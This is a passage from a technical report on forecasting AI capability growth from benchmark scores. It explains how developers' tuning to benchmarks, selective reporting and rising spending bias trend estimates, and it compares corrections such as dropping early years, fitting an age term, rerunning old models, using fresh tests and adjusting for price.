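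Combining many benchmarks seems to correct for benchmark age, since the benchmarks have different ages on any given date. Ho and colleagues combine them using the formula from the start of the report, σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), which gives the expected score of a model with capability C_m on a benchmark with difficulty D_b and sensitivity α_b.

Models that took several tests let a forecaster compare the difficulty of those tests. Suppose α is 1 on two tests, and a model scores 88% on one and 27% on the other. In logits those scores are about 2 and −1, so the second test is three units harder. If a later model takes only the second test and scores 50%, which is 0 in logits, it is one unit more capable than the first model.

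Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every α at one. It then adjusts them all together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

This leaves the scale undefined. The predictions stay the same if we add one unit to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every α. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, at zero and its α at one.

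The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same equation on a more convenient scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 4 November 2026 report on the index's switch to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

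### Why more benchmarks don't separate the two

Now suppose that tuning adds γ capability units for each year of a benchmark's age, and that people test each model when it comes out, on date t_m. Benchmark b came out on date L_b. The expected score is

σ(α_b[C_m + γ(t_m − L_b) − D_b]) = σ(α_b[(C_m + γt_m) − (D_b + γL_b)])

The first inner bracket depends only on the model and the second only on the benchmark. The fitting program will therefore estimate the model's capability as C_m + γt_m and the benchmark's difficulty as D_b + γL_b, and these values will predict scores exactly as well as the true ones. Ho and colleagues estimated a growth rate of 0.55 units a year, but 0.45 units of ability and 0.10 of tuning would fit their scores equally well.

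Rerunning a model on the benchmark at a later date helps separate capability from other causes of score changes, because any difference between the model's two scores can't come from a change in capability. A new test directly removes some of the effect of tuning. An outside measure can supply a growth rate that doesn't depend on the benchmark. Without any of these, the forecaster has to assume that tuning levels off.

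The data behind the joined scale may already include some useful reruns. But when a model has several scores from different test settings, Ho and colleagues keep only the highest. That is sensible for estimating what a model can do, but it discards the lower scores, and comparing those with the highest could reveal tuning.

### Shared tuning on a joined scale

If developers tune for only one benchmark, its scores will rise faster than the rest of the data predicts, and a forecaster can see the mismatch. Tuning for all the benchmarks raises the estimated capabilities instead.

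This can happen even if tuning levels off on each benchmark. Suppose tuning eventually adds 0.2 units to scores on each test. When an old test is nearly saturated, a new one that nobody has tuned for replaces it. Models that take both do worse on the new test than their inflated capability estimates imply, so the fit overestimates the new test's difficulty by 0.2 units. Once developers have tuned for the new test too, the fit overestimates the leading models' capabilities by 0.4 units. If a new generation of tests arrived every two years, tuning would add 0.1 units a year to these estimates for as long as this continued. Wang and colleagues built their SPEC series by joining successive test suites, so it can accumulate errors in the same way.

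A forecaster can limit the error by using old benchmarks on which scores can still rise, because tuning models for other tests doesn't raise scores on these. But most AI benchmarks saturate within a few years, and some within months.

Ho and colleagues looked for uneven tuning by comparing two groups of benchmarks from 2024 or later: nine on which leading AI companies had reported scores and ten on which they hadn't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with reported scores, which is about eleven weeks of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps almost as large, so the difference wasn't statistically significant.

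This is mildly reassuring about companies favouring particular tests. It reveals little about tuning that raises scores on both groups, such as general practice at exam questions or coding tasks. It also doesn't show whether the gap was growing.

Epoch AI acknowledges that selective reporting and optimization for benchmarks may bias its index. To reduce the bias from selective reporting, it runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. It also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers.

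### How well the joined scale forecasts

Ho and colleagues deliberately chose a hard test of their scale's forecasts. They fitted a trend line to data ending in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, and its forecast was slightly too low. When they allowed the line one change in slope, the best fit placed it in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

Recent bends in a trend line are hard to trust. When Ho and colleagues simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated data with no change in rate, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

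Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to the data up to some date and checking its predictions for the next six months, then adding one more result and repeating. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, predicted best on the three measures that accelerated. But a forecaster could not have drawn the reasoning line in mid-2024, because Epoch AI dates the first reasoning model to September 2024. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test did not establish the current rate of growth.

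The fourth measure didn't accelerate. It was based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. If so, part of the speed-up is specific to the kinds of task that developers train for. But there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

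### Dropping the first years

The simplest correction is to leave out a benchmark's first year or two and fit the line to the rest. This needs no information beyond the scores, but the forecaster should choose the cut-off before looking at the slopes, because otherwise it is easy to pick one that gives a convenient slope.

Discarding a benchmark's first two years of results fails when the jumps come late, as they did for TPC-D and several SPEC programs. Many AI benchmarks also don't last long enough for this method. Humanity's Last Exam is less than two years old, so there would be no results left to fit.

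Leaving out early data sometimes raises the estimated growth rate instead of lowering it. When Ho and colleagues included results from before 2023, growth on their scale fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports growth of about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though it describes the values from before 2023 as very uncertain. Slow growth in the early years of a whole index doesn't mean that any one benchmark started slowly.

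### Fitting an age term

A forecaster can instead keep all the data, add this report's tuning term, G(1 − exp(−age/τ)), to the trend line, and fit the term's size G and timescale τ along with the slope. On a joined scale, the forecaster can add the same term to C_m, with the date of each test as an extra input.

The method works best with many benchmarks of different ages that share one value of τ. A slowdown in AI as a whole would then bend all the curves on the same date, while shrinking gains from tuning would bend them at the same age. With only one benchmark, a forecaster can't tell the two apart. The smooth curve may also be the wrong shape, as it was for Summit's uneven gains on HPL-AI.

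The age term also can't correct for tuning that never fades. If companies keep finding new ways to train for a test, the fitted trend includes the steady part of that gain as if it were capability.

### Testing old systems again

In a rerun, the tester gives each record-holding model from several past dates the best current software, prompts and computing budget, then calculates the growth rate from the new scores. If an old model gains two doublings from better software and the newest model gains none, real progress between them was two doublings smaller than the original scores indicated.

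Rerunning old systems requires access to them. Models with downloadable weights remain available, but companies withdraw others, and operators eventually dismantle supercomputers. Rerunning even two or three systems is worthwhile if they are far apart in time.

Current software may not suit old models, as METR's rerun of GPT-4o suggests, so a tester should try several setups on each model, using the same number for all. Web access can instead inflate an old model's score, because the model may now find answers posted since its first test. A rerun doesn't change the model itself, so it can't reveal gains that came from training newer models for the test.

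### Borrowing a growth rate

If a new benchmark lacks a usable trend, a forecaster can estimate one from an older measure that has one. AI Impacts did this when it based its growth rate for graph search on arithmetic speed. To check that the relationship between the two measures holds steady, the forecaster needs systems with scores on both at more than one date. The method fails if the new benchmark depends on something that improves at a different rate, and any tuning that distorts the old trend also distorts the new estimate.

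For AI, a scale that joins different benchmarks can supply the older trend. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but α, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability, is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. If the best model rises from 140 to 155 points, about a year's growth at the recent pace, its expected score goes from 25% to 88% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 68% on WeirdML. A gain of over 60 percentage points in a year would be normal on ARC-AGI but a reason to suspect tuning on WeirdML.

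This is circular because tuning can make scores on a benchmark rise faster and so inflate its α. A forecaster can avoid most of this problem by estimating α from weak and strong models tested at about the same time.

### Fresh tests and equal practice

Reruns can't detect memorized answers, so the forecaster needs new questions written after the newest model finished training, and should give the same set to old and new models. If the new questions are a little harder than the originals, every model's score falls by about the same number of logits and the slope stays the same. If each generation of models got a different set, differences in difficulty between the sets could change the slope.

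Forecasters should fix the questions, or at least the way of producing them, before they see which ones have become easy. Some contests come close to this without extra work. Grace examined competitions for programs that solve logic puzzles, all run on fixed hardware. The organisers published their problems and reused some of them, so later programs could be tuned to known puzzles. Other problems came from random generators, which produced new ones of the same kind for each contest. Performance improved by 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. Surveys that chose their problems afterwards found much faster progress.

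Giving every model the same practice before testing, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, also removes the advantage of knowing a test's format. But it requires access to the models' weights, which rules out most of the leading models. It also overcorrects if newer models' earlier practice taught them a skill that people want. For example, a forecaster interested in software engineering shouldn't subtract everything that models learned from fixing software.

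### Adjusting for the number of tries

If a company discloses how many variants it tested, a forecaster can use the best-of-n calculation to subtract the expected benefit of choosing the best one. The calculation also requires the spread of the variants' scores and the correlation between them. Companies rarely publish any of these figures, so the forecaster usually has to use a range of guesses. If the variants really differ in quality, subtracting the full amount also removes some real improvement.

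More frequent releases can also distort a record series. When companies publish small improvements as they make them instead of saving them up, the chart has more points for that period, and an ordinary regression gives the period more weight. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing straight lines between successive records and weighting every day equally, and its main conclusions about acceleration held.

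### Progress at a fixed price

Scores can also rise because people spend more on each test. The system does produce better answers, so this isn't tuning. But growth that depends on rising budgets may not last.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the amount of text each model processed by the lowest price on the market, then compared two equations:

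logit(score) = a + β₁ × date

logit(score) = a + β₂ × date + p × log(price of the test)

β₁ is the ordinary growth rate, and β₂ is the growth rate at a fixed price. The first group of models in the table excludes any that an earlier model beat on both score and price. The second contains only models that set a record score.

| Benchmark | Models | Data points | Logits a year | Logits a year at a fixed price |
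|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Best value | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond | Record-setters | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best value | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record-setters | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | Best value | 42 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | Record-setters | 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress among the best-value models was associated with higher spending. At 1.30 logits a year, a score takes 1.7 years to rise from 50% to 90%, and at 0.68 logits a year it takes 3.2 years.

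The result is weaker for the record series that forecasters usually extend. Among the seven record-setters on GPQA Diamond, accounting for price made no difference, though seven points are too few to establish much. Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the best score available under various price limits, and found that progress on this test slowed under a limit. Neither approach proves that spending caused the gains. Larger models cost more to run and are often better in other ways too, so some of the gains linked to price may come from those other differences.

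The ordinary rate is the right one for predicting when an AI system will first do something, while the adjusted, fixed-price rate is better for predicting when AI will be cheap enough for wide use. Each year, the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold, while the cost of reaching any given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold, so a system that is too expensive when it sets a record may be affordable a year or two later.

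### Three corrections on one invented series

Suppose that capability doubles every year, tuning eventually adds three doublings, τ is 1.5 years, and selection and noise are zero. The record then stands at 0, 2.46, 4.21, 5.59 and 6.79 doublings in years zero to four. In year four, a forecaster wants to know when the record will reach 12 doublings.

Without a correction, the record has risen 6.79 doublings in four years, or 1.70 a year. Dropping the first two years leaves a rise of 2.58 doublings in two years, or 1.29 a year. When testers rerun the year-zero system with year-four methods, it scores 2.79 instead of 0, so better systems account for the remaining 4.00 doublings, or one a year. In all three cases, the forecaster extends the line from the year-four score.

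The age term requires a value for τ, so the table shows the best fit for three of them.

| Method | Capability growth (doublings a year) | Record reaches 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.70 | Year 7.1 |
| First two years dropped | 1.29 | Year 8.0 |
| Age term, τ = 1 year | 1.20 | Year 8.3 |
| Age term, τ = 1.5 years (true value) | 1.00 | Year 9.0 |
| Age term, τ = 3 years | 0.38 | Year 13.2 |
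| Rerun | 1.00 | Year 9.2 |
| True answer | 1.00 | Year 9.0 |

Dropping two years removes only about half of the error in the date, because some tuning remains in the later scores. The rerun gives exactly the right growth rate, and its date is slightly late only because it leaves out the 0.2 doublings that tuning has yet to add.

The age term is the least reliable, even though the invented data follow its formula exactly. Whether τ is one year or three, the fitted curve stays within 5% of all five scores. Real test results vary by more than that from one run to the next, so a forecaster couldn't tell which value was right. Yet the two values give capability growth that differs by a factor of three, and dates that are almost five years apart.

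The rerun could also give the wrong date. If the old system got only half of the possible gain from the new methods, perhaps because they didn't suit it, the growth estimate would be 1.35 doublings a year and the forecast date would be year 7.9. If tuning had raised scores without improving ability, the rerun would still give the right growth rate but the wrong level. Ability would be 4.0 doublings above its starting point in year four and wouldn't reach 12 doublings until year twelve.

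### When the early rise was real

Now suppose there was no tuning and capability grew by 1.7 doublings a year. The record reaches 12 doublings just after year seven. A forecaster who distrusts young benchmarks cuts the slope to 60%, or 1.02 doublings a year, and predicts that the record will reach 12 doublings in year 9.1, about two years too late. By year seven the record is two doublings, or a factor of four, above that forecast. In the earlier example, not correcting the trend made the forecast two years too early, so an unnecessary correction can cause as large an error as a missing one.

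A forecaster could make this mistake with Epoch AI's index, which has recently grown by 15 points a year. Cutting that growth to 60% of its value gives 9 points a year, barely more than the rate before April 2024, and would treat nearly all of the acceleration as an artefact. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes a similar change in METR's time horizons, which leave less room for early tuning.

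A steady trend line gives no sign that gains are running out, so a forecaster needs other evidence to discount it, such as a rerun or a known one-time improvement. If the line has already bent, the recent slope is usually the better guide to future scores, whatever caused the bend.

### A short procedure

1. Decide whether the forecast is about a score, an ability or an ability at some price.
2. Convert the scores to logarithms or logits. Record when each test took place, how old the benchmark was, what the run cost and how many tries there were, if anyone knows.
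3. Calculate the slope with all the data, without the first year or two, and from an older measure or a joined scale. If the three agree, a large correction is probably unnecessary.
4. If they disagree, rerun an old record-holder with current methods. To forecast ability, give the oldest and newest available systems a fresh test as well.
5. Assign a probability to each slope that survives, and calculate a date from each.

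The last step matters because an average slope can hide the disagreement. In the invented series, a forecaster who gives equal odds to 1.7 and 1.0 doublings a year should report that the record may reach 12 around year seven or around year nine. Averaging the slopes gives 1.35 and a single date just before year eight, which neither explanation supports. The final range should cover both dates and the ordinary uncertainty around each.

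Published error bars usually cover only ordinary statistical error. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for growth is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. At those rates, another advance of one unit, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, would take 18 to 27 months. Using their slopes from before and after April 2024 instead gives 17 to 34 months. The choice of period therefore adds seven months to the slowest estimate, before any allowance for tuning.

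Fitting the model can add more error. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a related model that its developers fitted ten times. Four of the runs settled on a somewhat different solution, which moved the predicted dates when AI would pass groups of human experts by a few months to years. Nearly saturated tests are another source of error. Using a simplified version of Epoch's index, *A benchmark is a sensor* finds that a single score can determine a model's capability to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. At 15 points a year, 4 points is about three months of progress.

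An honest range can be wide. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI estimates that better software and data reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, with a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. A hundredfold reduction would take two years at the best guess, 14 months at the fast end and more than six and a half years at the slow end. The essay treats tuning to benchmarks as a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since some of the gains carry over to other work. For a forecaster with no rerun or fresh test, that is a reason to extend the range towards later dates while leaving the central estimate close to the uncorrected trend.
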